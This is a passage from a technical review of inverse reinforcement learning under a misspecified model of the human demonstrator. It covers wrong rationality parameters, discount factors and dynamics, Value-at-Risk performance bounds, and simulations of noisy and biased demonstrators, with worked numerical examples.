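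Many more errors in the Boltzmann model are harmless by the looser standard. The inferred reward has the right optimal policies as long as the person takes every action with some positive probability and takes the best actions most often, even if how often they take the others doesn't match how good those are. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0.9 and 0, and the person picks them 60%, 10% and 30% of the time, perhaps because the worst one is tempting. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 2 correctly identifies the best action. But it infers that the second action is worse than the best by ln(6)/2 = 0.90, when the real difference is 0.1, and that the third is worse by ln(2)/2 = 0.35, when the real difference is 1.

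A robot that takes the best action has a true loss of zero here, so any bound on its loss holds. But people also want bounds for suboptimal policies, perhaps because the robot cannot carry out the best one. With enough data, the learner in this example would report a loss of about 0.35 for the third action.

By the stricter standard, the only harmless error in the Boltzmann model is a wrong β. The likelihood depends only on the product of β and the reward, so a wrong β just rescales the inferred reward, which does not change the order of policies. The error is harmless even if the person's β depends on their reward, so that people with some preferences choose more carefully than people with others.

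The third model, maximal causal entropy, assumes that the person maximises reward plus a weight α times the randomness (entropy) of their choices, now and in the future, so they like to keep options open. Suppose one door leads to a single exit worth 1 and another leads to ten exits worth 0.9 each. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, the odds that the person takes the second door are 10 × exp(−0.1/0.5), about 8 to 1. A Boltzmann learner with β = 2 would conclude that the second door is worth about 1.05 more than the first, although it leads to 0.1 less reward. Neither model is robust to the other in general, although they are similar and researchers sometimes treat them as interchangeable.

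| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the optimal policies | Errors that preserve the order of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | none | none, and a correct model does not recover the order either |
| Boltzmann rationality | any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | a wrong β |
| Maximal causal entropy | no simple description | a wrong α |

### A wrong β and the size of a loss

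Of the three operations, only scaling affects policy loss. Shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount, and redistribution does not change returns. So if two rewards order all policies the same way, policy losses under one are a fixed multiple of those under the other. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) notes that a wrong β causes this kind of scaling. In the two-option example, an error that is harmless by both of their standards makes the loss look one fifth as large as it is.

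They do not discuss performance bounds, but their result suggests a way to protect such a bound against a wrong β. If the learner states the loss as a fraction of the difference in return between the best and worst policies, any fixed multiple of the reward cancels. With a flat prior over weights of unlimited size, the posterior for β times the weights does not depend on the β the learner assumes, provided the data are informative enough for that posterior to exist. The bound on the fraction is therefore the same for β = 2 and β = 10 at every sample size. This does not help the learner with only two options, because there B is the worst policy and its fraction is always 1.

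Brown and Niekum's method also fixes the scale, but it does so before sampling, which brings the problem back. In the earlier example with two features, the true weights were 0.8 and 0.2, and the learner with β = 10 settled on 0.88 and 0.12. These weights can rank policies in the wrong order. Giving up five units of the second feature for one unit of the first loses 0.2 under the true weights but appears to gain about 0.28 under the inferred ones. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the learner can't fit the behaviour perfectly. Skalse and Abate show that their results carry over to restricted sets of rewards, such as weighted sums of features, but the perfect fit must then come from a reward in the restricted set. With β = 10 and absolute weights that add up to 1, no weights reproduce this person's choices.

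Sampling weights of any size and rescaling each sample afterwards would fix this. The samples would then centre on 0.16 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. With enough data, the bound on the loss from giving up a unit of the second feature would approach 0.2 instead of 0.12. This works only if β is the only error in the model, and it gives the loss only relative to the total size of the person's preferences. Expressing the loss in an outside unit, such as injuries or money, still requires other evidence about the scale.

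### Wrong discount factors and wrong dynamics

Equivalence is all or nothing, so it doesn't separate a slightly wrong reward from a terrible one. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces it with a distance between rewards, the STARC metric. To remove the effects of shaping and redistribution, Skalse and Abate replace each reward with the smallest one those two operations can produce from it. They then rescale both results to length 1 and take half the Euclidean distance between them. A distance of 0 means that two rewards order all policies alike, and 1 means they order them in exactly opposite ways. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

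This distance limits how much performance a policy can lose. Suppose that the policy π₂ is at least as good as π₁ under an inferred reward R₂. Then for some constant U,

V(π₁; R₁) − V(π₂; R₁) ≤ U · d(R₁, R₂) · (best return − worst return, both under R₁)

An upper bound on the distance between the inferred reward and the true one would therefore give a performance bound, but only for environments with the transition probabilities and discount factor used to compute the distance.

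However, Skalse and Abate prove that no such limit below 0.5 exists if the learner has the wrong discount factor, however small the error. This applies to all three standard models, and to any other whose predictions do not change under potential shaping. In their example, a person can reach a goal from the starting state directly or through a middle state. Adding γx to the reward for entering the middle state and subtracting x from the reward for leaving it does not affect the value of the detour for someone whose discount factor is γ, but changes it by (γ − γ′)x for someone whose discount factor is γ′. With γ = 0.95, γ′ = 0.94 and x = 100, the detour becomes more valuable by 1, which reverses any preference for the direct route smaller than 1.

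The example needs rewards of 100 to produce a distortion of 1. If no state's potential exceeds M in absolute value, shaping for the factor γ changes a policy's return under γ′, apart from the fixed starting amount, by at most M·|γ − γ′|/(1 − γ′). With γ = 0.95 and γ′ = 0.94, this bound is M/6. So a prior that rules out very large rewards that nearly cancel would also rule out the worst cases. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the set of rewards, but warn that the true reward must then be in that set.

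They prove the same kind of theorem for wrong dynamics, meaning wrong beliefs about where each action leads. Their example is a slippery grid that wraps around at the edges, where a step to the right takes the person straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability. One reward gives 1 for each of these moves, and another gives −1 for the straight move and 2 for either diagonal. Stepping right is worth 1 on average under both, so if leftward moves have the opposite values, nobody can tell the two rewards apart from behaviour on this grid. On a grid without slipping, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

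The same example shows why rewards transfer badly even if the learner's model of the human is perfect. In the longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate prove that rewards that explain the same policy can be at the maximum distance of 1 from each other once the dynamics or the discount factor changes. Similarly, Hong and colleagues do not analyse performance because some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned reward and the true one, and without prior knowledge of the test environment they cannot derive a performance bound from the error in the reward.

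A reward posterior handles this ambiguity better than a single best guess. The two grid rewards have the same likelihood, so a posterior that gives weight to both will produce a large bound when the learner computes losses on the grid without slipping. But the learner has to know which environment the robot will enter, and the hypothesis space has to contain both rewards, which it won't if its rewards depend only on the direction the person meant to move. The usual statement of a Value-at-Risk bound includes neither condition.

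Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose policy is always close to the one the learner's model predicts, whatever the cause of the difference. They prove that for any continuous model, including the Boltzmann model, no degree of closeness guarantees a distance below 1. The simplest reason is that two people with very weak but opposite preferences both choose almost at random, so a tiny change in behaviour is enough to make one look like the other. Fixing the overall size of the reward does not remove the problem, because potential shaping can take up nearly all of that size and leave the real preferences as weak as before.

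The theorem requires the hypothesis space to contain every reward of some fixed size, and a space of rewards built from a short list of features doesn't meet this condition. If the weights on the features have a fixed scale and no mixture of the features gives all policies the same return, a standard continuity argument shows that a small enough change in behaviour causes only a small error in the reward. This argument isn't in Skalse and Abate's paper, and it doesn't show how small the change has to be.

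### Reward error as a multiple of model error

Hong and colleagues describe the reward by a list of parameters θ, such as feature weights, and measure the inference error by the squared distance between the inferred θ and the true θ. Their learner picks the θ that makes the observed actions most probable under its model of the human, rather than computing a posterior. They measure the error in that model by the KL divergence between the person's real action probabilities and the assumed ones. Throughout, they assume that a unique θ fits the data best under the true model of the human, and that it is the true θ.

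One negative theorem concerns tasks with continuous actions. For any such task, assumed model and data set, there is a demonstrator whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to the assumed model, for every reward and in every state, and whose most likely actions are exactly the ones in the data. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest the parameter space allows.

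In their example, the person picks a number a between 0 and 1, and the reward favours numbers near 0 when θ is near 0 and numbers near 1 when θ is near 1. The assumed model is Boltzmann rationality. The real person follows it too, except that if θ is below 0.001, they are a billion times more likely to pick a number in an interval 10⁻¹² wide around the one the learner happens to observe. The extra probability is only about a thousandth, and the divergence is about 0.02. But if the observed number is 0.9, the learner concludes θ is near 1, while the real person's θ is below 0.001. This is essentially the construction behind Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan's brittleness theorem. Hong and colleagues call it adversarial and think it unlikely in practice.

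Their positive theorem assumes strong log-concavity. For every state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability, as a function of θ, must curve downwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c, for some positive constant c. Then

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E KL( real behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour )

where θ̃ is the inferred parameter vector and θ* the true one. The left-hand average is over data sets. The right-hand one is over the states that the person visits, and only under the true reward, so the model may be badly wrong about rewards the person does not have.

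With plenty of data, the bound holds because the assumed model predicts the person's choices best at θ̃, and the divergence there cannot be below zero. The fit at θ* is therefore worse than the fit at θ̃ by at most the divergence at θ*. Because the log-probabilities curve at least as sharply as c requires, a gap of that size limits the distance between θ* and θ̃. With this much data, θ̃ is the pseudo-true reward from the previous section, so the theorem limits how far the centre of the posterior can be from the truth. The theorem does not account for sampling error. Hong and colleagues define θ* as the best fit to the data under the true model, so if the assumed model is exactly right, the right-hand side is zero for a data set of any size.

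The theorem's usefulness depends on the size of c. In the two-option example with an assumed β of 10, the curvature is 100·p(1−p), where p is the predicted probability of A, and it becomes tiny when the model is nearly certain. If the learner considers gaps between −0.5 and 0.5, the smallest curvature, c, is 0.66. The divergence at the true gap is 0.77, so the theorem limits the error to √(2 × 0.77/0.66), or about 1.5. The actual error is 0.4, and no two gaps in the range differ by more than 1. If the range runs from −1 to 1, c falls to 0.0045 and the limit rises to about 18. For a model this wrong, the theorem holds but the limit is too loose to be informative. The theorem is more useful when the model's errors are small, although the limit shrinks only with the square root of the divergence, so cutting it tenfold requires a divergence a hundred times smaller.

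Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence for two specific human biases, using the entropy-based version of noisy rationality. If a person has wrong beliefs about the dynamics, and Δ is the largest total difference between the person's transition probabilities and the assumed ones for any state and action, the divergence is at most

2·|A|·R_max·Δ / (1 − γ)²

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest possible reward. If the person is myopic, with a discount factor γ* where the learner assumes γ̃, it is at most

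2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

When log-concavity holds, both limits go to zero as the bias does, so a better model of the bias gives a better guarantee. But the limits are too large to use in a performance bound as they stand. With five actions, a largest reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, a Δ of 0.01 gives a limit of 40. Discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94 give a limit of 33. The fivefold error in β in the two-option example produced a divergence of only 0.77.

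### Why the two groups reach different conclusions

Hong and colleagues show that a slightly wrong discount factor leads to a slightly wrong reward, while Skalse and Abate show that it can lead to a reward almost unrelated to the true one. The results differ partly because they measure the distance between rewards differently. Skalse and Abate object that squared distance can be very large when two rewards rank all policies the same way, and very small when they rank them in opposite ways. They are right that it doesn't measure what matters for policy optimisation.

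The assumption of a unique best reward matters more. Potential shaping changes a reward without changing the behaviour that the Boltzmann model predicts. If the reward's parameters allow any shaping, the log-probabilities are flat along that direction and c is zero. Strong log-concavity thus excludes exactly the pairs of rewards that Skalse and Abate use in their proofs about discount factors and dynamics. Neither group states this connection, but it suggests a way to read the two results together. As a direction in the space of rewards becomes harder to detect from behaviour, c shrinks and the bound of Hong and colleagues grows without limit, and Skalse and Abate's counterexamples arise in this situation.

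The two groups also mean different things by a small error. Skalse and Abate allow any pair of rewards to serve as a counterexample, even if nobody would ever have those preferences, and they assume unlimited data. Hong and colleagues average over data sets and over the states the person visits. They describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails, and they warn that relying on the guarantee without checking its conditions could lead to catastrophically bad inferences that go unnoticed. But in their simulations of biased demonstrators, the reward error rose smoothly with the divergence. So for rewards with few features and mild errors in the human model, their optimism seems better supported than the worst cases would suggest. It would be unwise to extend it to rewards with thousands of free parameters.

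*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies rewards that are weighted sums of features, with a learner that assumes maximal causal entropy. It replaces the assumption of log-concavity with one that is easier to check, that the learner's objective curves upwards in every direction at the best-fitting weights. The paper proves that this holds if and only if no two weight vectors predict the same behaviour, which a designer can investigate from the features and the environment before collecting data. Under this condition, the squared distance between the learned weights and the best-fitting ones falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, even if the model of the person is wrong. More data does not shrink the distance between the best-fitting weights and the person's true ones.

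Their analysis also contains a more reassuring result about the learner's performance relative to the demonstrator's. The learner chooses reward weights so that its predicted policy activates each feature as often, on average, as the demonstrator does. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, the predicted policy earns the same return as the demonstrator in the same environment, up to sampling error, however the demonstrator chooses actions. This holds only if the best-fitting weights are not at the edge of the allowed range, so it can fail when the scale of the weights is fixed. It also covers only the noisy policy that the model predicts, not a robot that acts optimally for the learned weights. The result doesn't bound policy loss, because the demonstrator may perform badly, and a robot that matches a nurse who lifts patients carelessly will be just as careless.

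### Learning the human model together with the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot determine both a person's reward and how they choose. This limits a learner that, instead of assuming how the person chooses, puts a prior on possible models of the human and infers the model and the reward together.

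The learner now looks for a pair consisting of a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns a reward into behaviour. Any pair that produces the observed policy explains the data perfectly, and there are far too many such pairs. The person may be fully rational and value doing exactly what they did, for its own sake. They may value nothing and have a planner that outputs the same policy whatever the reward. Or they may want the opposite of what a sensible observer would conclude, and systematically act against their own wishes.

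Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule these out, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. A sensible pair, with a realistic planner full of human biases and a realistic reward, is a program that generates the person's policy. Adding a short, fixed instruction to that program gives a planner that outputs the same policy whatever the reward. The absurd pair is therefore at most slightly more complicated than the sensible one, and may be much simpler, because it doesn't have to separate biases from values. Skalse and Abate describe these as degenerate solutions that the joint problem always has when the learner favours joint simplicity.

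Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem is not about performance bounds, but it implies that a bound can depend heavily on the designer's prior beliefs about human nature, however much data the learner has. Suppose that the learner's prior gives a 6% probability to the person acting against their own wishes, and that it treats every reward and its negative as equally plausible. A person pursuing a reward and a person acting against its negative would behave identically, so no amount of data changes the 6%. If the person does act against their own wishes, the policy that seems best is the worst possible one. A 95% bound on its loss therefore ends up close to the entire difference between the best policy and the worst, however many demonstrations the person gives. If the prior had given that possibility 4%, the bound would ignore it.

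Narrower extensions can work. In the example with two features, a learner that treats β as unknown sees the person take the first feature 83% of the time and the second 60%, which implies that β times the weights is 1.6 and 0.4. Since the weights add up to 1, β is 2 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, which is correct. But the learner has assumed that the person is equally careful about both features. Someone with weights of 0.5 each, whose β is 3.2 when the first feature is at stake and 0.8 when the second is, behaves the same way. For that person, the true loss from forgoing a unit of the second feature is 0.5, but the learner's bound approaches 0.2.

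Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations on similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the biases. That knowledge has to come from outside the demonstrations. For example, if a designer studied how carefully people choose when different features are at stake, the learner could distinguish the person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 from the one with equal weights.

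## Simulations that vary how noisy the demonstrator is

The theorems do not show how much a wrong β matters in a task with many steps and few demonstrations. Brown and Niekum tested this in the paper that introduced the Value-at-Risk bound (2017, conference version 2018). They drew a true reward at random, simulated a demonstrator who pursued it, computed the bound from the demonstrations alone, and compared it with the true loss. The experiments are small and old, but they measure how often the bound holds, which later work on β mostly does not.

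### Perfect demonstrations

The first test used 200 random nine-by-nine grid worlds. Each cell has one of eight features, and the reward for being in a cell is the weight of its feature. A move goes in the intended direction 70% of the time and sideways otherwise, and the discount factor is 0.9. The demonstrator followed an optimal policy for 100 steps from one of nine starting cells, and the learner assumed β = 100. The evaluated policy was optimal for the learner's most probable reward. Brown and Niekum define accuracy as the share of the 200 worlds in which the bound exceeds the true loss.

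The VaR bounds were highly accurate and became tight after a few demonstrations. To compare them with older guarantees, Brown and Niekum repeated the test with a policy from Abbeel and Ng's (2004) projection algorithm. Syed and Schapire (2008) had proved a bound for that algorithm, using Hoeffding's inequality to limit how far the demonstrator's feature counts, averaged over a sample, are likely to be from their true averages. All the bounds below have 95% confidence.

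| Demonstrations | 0.95-VaR bound | 0.99-VaR bound | Hoeffding-style bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 1.14 | 142.59 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 63.77 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 47.53 |
| 23,146 | not run | not run | 0.94 |
| Average accuracy | 98% | 100% | 100% |

No policy in these worlds can lose more than 10. The weights' absolute values add up to 1, so the best and worst terrain differ by at most 1 per step, and with a discount factor of 0.9 a difference of 1 per step adds up to 10. A Hoeffding-style bound of 143 is therefore true of every policy, and by the table's figures it takes about 200 demonstrations to fall below 10. (The formula in the paper's appendix gives 102 for one demonstration instead of 143, which would halve the 23,146, but the conclusion is the same.)

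The VaR bound gets its advantage from its assumptions, which nearly all hold in this test. The true reward comes from the learner's prior, the features are the right ones, and a perfect demonstrator behaves almost exactly as β = 100 predicts. The calibration argument then implies coverage of about 95% or a little more. The 98% is therefore good evidence that the sampling works, but little evidence about real people.

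Brown and Niekum also deliberately gave the policy under test a wrong action in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, the accuracy of every bound except the 0.99-VaR fell as the number of wrong actions rose. After nine demonstrations, accuracy stayed above 95%, even for policies that were wrong in more than three quarters of the cells.

### A demonstrator who slips

In the more important experiment, the demonstrator took an optimal action 80% of the time and a random one 20% of the time, while the learner's β varied. Brown and Niekum found that β values above 1 and up to 10 gave highly accurate bounds that were tighter than a worst-case bound from feature counts. The bounds got tighter as β rose, and at β = 50 they often fell below the true loss.

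No value of β is correct for this demonstrator, because its slips are equally likely however much worse the chosen action is. If one of the four actions is best, the demonstrator takes it 85% of the time, including the times when a random action happens to be the best one. If the other three are each worse by Δ, a Boltzmann-rational person takes the best action 85% of the time when βΔ = 2.83. The matching β is therefore 28 if Δ = 0.1 and 2.8 if Δ = 1.

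A β of 50 is too high because a few slips then outweigh many correct actions. Suppose the demonstrator takes 17 correct actions and makes 3 slips in cells where a slip lowers the return by 0.5, and the learner compares the true reward with one under which all four actions are equally good. Each correct action multiplies the odds in favour of the true reward by at most 4, while each slip divides them by about 38 if β = 10 and by about 18 billion if β = 50. At β = 10 the correct actions easily outweigh the slips. At β = 50 the odds favour the other reward by a factor of more than 10²⁰, so the learner infers that the demonstrator is indifferent between the actions. The two rewards are equally likely at a β of about 18.

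Brown and Niekum deleted duplicate state-action pairs, which probably made this worse. If the demonstrator passes through one cell twenty times, with 17 correct moves and one slip in each of the other three directions, deletion leaves one copy of each of the four actions. The demonstrator then appears to have chosen at random in that cell. Their experiment does not separate this effect from that of β.

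The bound gets tighter as it goes wrong because the learner uses the same posterior to choose the policy and to compute the bound. The policy is optimal for the most probable reward. As β rises, the sampled rewards concentrate around that reward, and the policy loses less under them. If every sample were the same reward, the bound would be zero, whatever the true loss. The remaining rewards are also those under which the demonstrator's observed mistakes lose little value. Tightness is therefore useless for choosing β, since a designer who tried several values and kept the one with the smallest bound would pick the worst of them.

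This matters even more when the algorithm minimises the bound directly. In another of Brown and Niekum's examples, a single demonstration shows that red cells are worse than white ones but not by how much. Their algorithm starts from the best policy for the most probable reward. It repeatedly makes the single action change that most lowers the 0.99-VaR, until no change lowers it further, and ends with a policy that avoids red. This caution comes entirely from the posterior's spread, so a learner that assumed too high a β would have less spread to hedge against.

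### A bound that needs no β

Brown and Niekum's baseline is the worst-case bound mentioned earlier, the largest difference in any single feature count between the demonstrator and the policy under test. It avoids the problem by ignoring how the demonstrator chooses. Let μ_D and μ_π be the discounted feature counts of the demonstrator and of the policy under test, and let d = μ_D − μ_π. If the demonstrator is optimal, the policy loss is w·d. Then

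w·d = Σ wᵢdᵢ ≤ Σ |wᵢ|·|dᵢ| ≤ max |dᵢ| · Σ |wᵢ| = max |dᵢ|

where the last step uses the condition that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. Abbeel and Ng had used the Euclidean length of d instead, which is never smaller.

This bound always held in the first test with perfect demonstrations, but it can be a poor guide. In their driving simulator, Brown and Niekum gave the learner one 100-step demonstration in which the driver avoided collisions and changed lanes at random. They bounded the loss of three policies and averaged the results over 20 repetitions.

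| Policy | Collisions | 0.95-VaR bound | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| stays on the road, tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last. Some lane feature is active at every step and the collision feature only occasionally, so the largest difference in feature counts comes from the safe policy keeping right. The VaR bound ranks the policies correctly because the demonstration makes it unlikely that the driver cares only about lanes.

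The worst-case bound fails if the demonstrator isn't optimal. The true loss is the demonstrator's own loss plus the difference between the demonstrator's return and the policy's, and max |dᵢ| limits only the difference. A robot that copies a careless demonstrator exactly therefore gets a bound of zero. If someone can vouch that the demonstrator loses at most L, adding L to the bound fixes this, and L may be easier to judge than β. No similar correction works for a missing feature, because d doesn't include that feature's contribution to the loss. The demonstrator's counts are also only estimates, which is probably why this bound also lost accuracy with a single demonstration when the policy under test was bad.

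### Why β needs a fixed scale

The obvious remedy is to learn β from data, but the learner has to fix the scale of the weights first. As in the two-option example, behaviour depends only on the product of β and the weights.

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, estimate both the reward weights and the temperature (the inverse of β) in two-player zero-sum games. Their estimator finds the ratio of weights to temperature by least squares, then splits the ratio by assuming that the weights have a known length. They prove that this identifies both if and only if the features distinguish every pair of weight vectors and the players do not choose uniformly at random. Under uniform play the ratio is zero, so it can't be split. If the assumed length is wrong by some factor, the estimated temperature is wrong by the same factor, but the relative weights are unaffected.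 In simulations with 20 actions per player, the error in the weights' direction stayed low as the assumed length varied from a tenth to ten times the true length.

So an estimate of β can't be interpreted without knowing how the weights were scaled. The person in the earlier example has β = 2 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 if the absolute values of the weights add up to 1, but β = 1.65 and weights of 0.97 and 0.24 if the squares add up to 1 instead.

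According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), without such a convention the learner can identify β only from choices made under a reward it already knows.

### Estimating β, or averaging over it

Brown and Niekum point to Zheng, Liu and Ni, who in 2014 learned β by expectation maximisation. This kind of algorithm uses its current guess at β to work out how probable each reward is, then keeps those probabilities fixed and picks the β that makes the demonstrations most probable on average. It repeats these two steps, and with a fixed reward scale it can settle on a sensible value. Zheng, Liu and Ni had many demonstrations of differing quality, and Brown and Niekum ask whether the method would work with a few demonstrations of similar quality.

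Estimating β from a short demonstration is probably unreliable. If some reward makes every observed action strictly the best one, the likelihood keeps rising as β grows, so the best-fitting β is infinite. Someone who errs in 15% of steps gets through ten steps without an error about 20% of the time. In at least about one in five such data sets, the estimate would therefore describe a careless demonstrator as perfect, and the bound would be computed from that wrong estimate.

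Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, use calibration data instead. They tell the person which reward r′ to pursue, record the choices, and pick the β that maximises

Σ ( β·r′(c) − log Σ exp(β·r′(b)) )

where the outer sum runs over the recorded choices c and the inner one over the options b available each time. For single choices, this selects the β at which a Boltzmann-rational chooser would earn the same average reward as the person did. In their simulations, the person gave five responses under each of four calibration rewards, and the average error in β was about 0.05.

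The fitted β carries over to a new task only if the person's mistakes depend on the reward lost in the way the model assumes. Brown and Niekum's demonstrator slips equally often however much reward is lost. Fitting β to choices where a slip loses 0.1 gives 28, which is ten times too high for choices where a slip loses 1. For this demonstrator, a different likelihood would help more than a better β. According to the survey, Christiano and colleagues assumed in 2017 that people answer at random 10% of the time and otherwise follow the Boltzmann model. With 20% random actions and four options, such a likelihood gives every action a probability between 0.05 and 0.85. A single slip can then shift the odds between two rewards by a factor of at most 17, however large β is.

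People may also be more careful with some kinds of feedback than with others. Ghosal and colleagues fitted separate values of β for demonstrations, comparisons between two trajectories, and emergency stops, where the person chooses when to halt the robot. They tested this with seven people on a grid whose four colours had different rewards, displayed on the screen. Demonstrations were hard because the agent moved six times a second and kept moving in its last direction if the person did nothing. Comparisons had no time limit. For each of five rewards, they fitted β to the same person's data from the other four. Compared with β = 1 for everything, the fitted values gave better results for demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001), but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34). The 35 trials came from only seven people,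 so if the tests treated the trials as independent, as the error bars do, the p-values are too small.

The most informative kind of feedback for the robot to request depends on β. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, the learner gained the most information from demonstrations when the person was careful and from comparisons when the person was careless. A careless demonstrator has many options and often picks an uninformative one, but a comparison can leave those options out.

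*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) gives β a separate value for each feature. After a first round of demonstrations, the robot asks the person to attend to particular features, then treats the person as careful about those features and careless about the rest. This could help with someone who cares about the features equally but attends to them unequally. But the designers assign the high and low β values, so a wrong guess about attention would mislead the learner as a wrong β does.

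The remaining option is to keep β uncertain. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis put a gamma distribution on β and sample it together with the reward. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) also puts a prior on β. Each sampled reward then has its own β, and the VaR procedure runs as before.

Averaging over β makes a high-confidence bound noticeably more cautious, because the upper tail of the loss comes from low values of β. In the two-option example, the true loss is 0.5, and a learner that assumes β = 10 reports 0.13 after 200 choices. If the learner instead gives β = 10 a prior probability of 90% and β = 2 a prior probability of 10%, its 95% bound is about 0.59. This protection comes from the prior and would disappear if the prior excluded the true value of β.

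A prior that looks harmless can also cause problems. Sampling weights of any size and rescaling them afterwards, as suggested earlier, implicitly averages over β, using a prior the designer may not have noticed. With eight features and a flat prior over all weight vectors whose absolute values add up to at most 100, the implied β exceeds 50 with 99.6% probability, because nearly all the volume of an eight-dimensional region lies near its surface. Plenty of data would overcome this prior, but with only one or two demonstrations, the learner would start out with almost all its probability on values of β in the range where Brown and Niekum's bounds failed.

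### Guessing too high and guessing too low

If β has to be guessed, most of the evidence favours guessing low. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, assuming β = 1 for a much noisier person produced clearly worse policies than fitting β, while assuming β = 1 for a more careful person did little harm. With short-sighted simulated demonstrators, lowering the assumed value from 1 to 0.5 improved the results and raising it to 5 made them worse. These findings are about the regret of the policy that is best for the posterior mean reward. When Ghosal and colleagues measured the error in the reward itself, underestimating β did harm too. That error matters for a performance bound, which depends on the sizes of rewards as well as on which policy they favour.

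They also offer a theoretical explanation. If a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward shrinks exponentially as β grows. This is correct and describes what goes wrong at β = 50. Two other claims are too strong as stated: that the learner always becomes more confident as β grows, and that if the person always chooses perfectly, no reward fits better than the true one at any β. Suppose the person picks the best option and two candidate rewards both favour it, one by 1 and the other by 0.01. The two rewards are equally probable at β = 0. The first has a probability of 66% at β = 5, and they are equal again at β = 10,000. The learner's confidence therefore rises and then falls. If the second reward is the true one, a learner that assumes β = 5 prefers the wrong reward even though the person made no mistake.

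Bajgar and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2026. In grid worlds, they tested every pairing of true and assumed β from four values that ranged from random to optimal behaviour, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They measured how much probability the learner gave to the best action in new situations, compared with the demonstrator. With few demonstrations, the learner did best when it assumed the demonstrator was noisier than they really were. With more data, the best assumed β was closer to the true one, though slightly underestimating β still seemed better than overestimating it. They do not report how often the posterior's intervals contained the truth when the assumed β was wrong.

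Other recent theory mostly takes β as known. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists estimating it as future work. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the environments in which an expert demonstrates. With the right β, the learned policy's worst loss across those environments falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rounds of demonstrations. With a wrong β, the guarantee has an additional error proportional to the expert's suboptimality. Small mistakes in β should have a mild effect, because a wrong β acts like a rescaled reward, and in the paper's analysis the loss from a small reward error grows with the square of that error. But a stated bound on the policy's loss can be wrong even when the true loss is small.

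Guessing β too low can also make bounds unsafe when the reward scale is fixed in advance. Suppose a person with β = 10 and weights of 0.8 and 0.2 repeatedly chooses between nothing and a unit of one feature, with each feature offered equally often. They take the first feature nearly always and the second 88% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 2 can't match such consistent choices with weights that add up to 1, and its best fit is about 0.65 and 0.35. With enough data, its bound on the loss from giving up a unit of the first feature approaches 0.65, but the true loss is 0.8. In the earlier example, where the guess was too high, the bound for the second feature approached 0.12 instead of 0.2. Guessing low gives the proportionally smaller error here, and with few demonstrations the wider posterior would usually cover the true loss, but more data would remove that protection.

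## Simulations of biased and constrained demonstrators

When a demonstrator makes random mistakes, the correct actions usually outweigh them given enough data. A short-sighted demonstrator makes the same mistake every time, so more demonstrations don't correct it. Something similar happens when a person chooses well but lacks options that the learner thinks they had. Researchers mostly study these errors with simulated people, because they can't recruit someone with exactly one known bias or observe a real person's true reward.

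### People with altered planning

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulates people by changing the Bellman equation, the formula behind optimal planning, one part at a time. The equation sets the value of a state equal to the value of its best action, and the value of an action equal to the average, over the possible next states, of the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state.

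- Choosing the best action. The Boltzmann-rational person replaces the maximum with a softened version and acts with noise.
- Beliefs about where actions lead. One person thinks the world is more predictable than it is, or less. Another overrates the chance of good outcomes, or of bad ones.
- The reward itself. One person feels gains and losses less than proportionally, and weighs losses by a factor of their own.
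- Adding up over time. One person cares about the best single moment instead of the total.
- Discounting. One person has too low a discount factor, another plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and a third discounts the near future steeply and the far future gently.

The main experiment used 20 random decision problems with ten states and two actions. Three of the states each had one of four possible rewards, giving 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps, knew the exact type and strength of the person's bias, and computed the exact posterior. Chan and colleagues scored the learner by log loss, the average of −ln P(R\*|D), where R\* is the true reward and D is the observed data. Lower scores are better, and a learner that ignores the data scores ln 64, or about 4.16.

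Every bias except distorted gains and losses gave a better score than perfect rationality at some strength. With 30 steps, the most informative demonstrator was an optimist, followed by one who treated all possible outcomes of an action as nearly equally likely, and then a Boltzmann-rational one with β = 10. Chan and colleagues chose the best strength for each bias from the same data they used for the comparison, which slightly overstates the benefit of the biases. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse.

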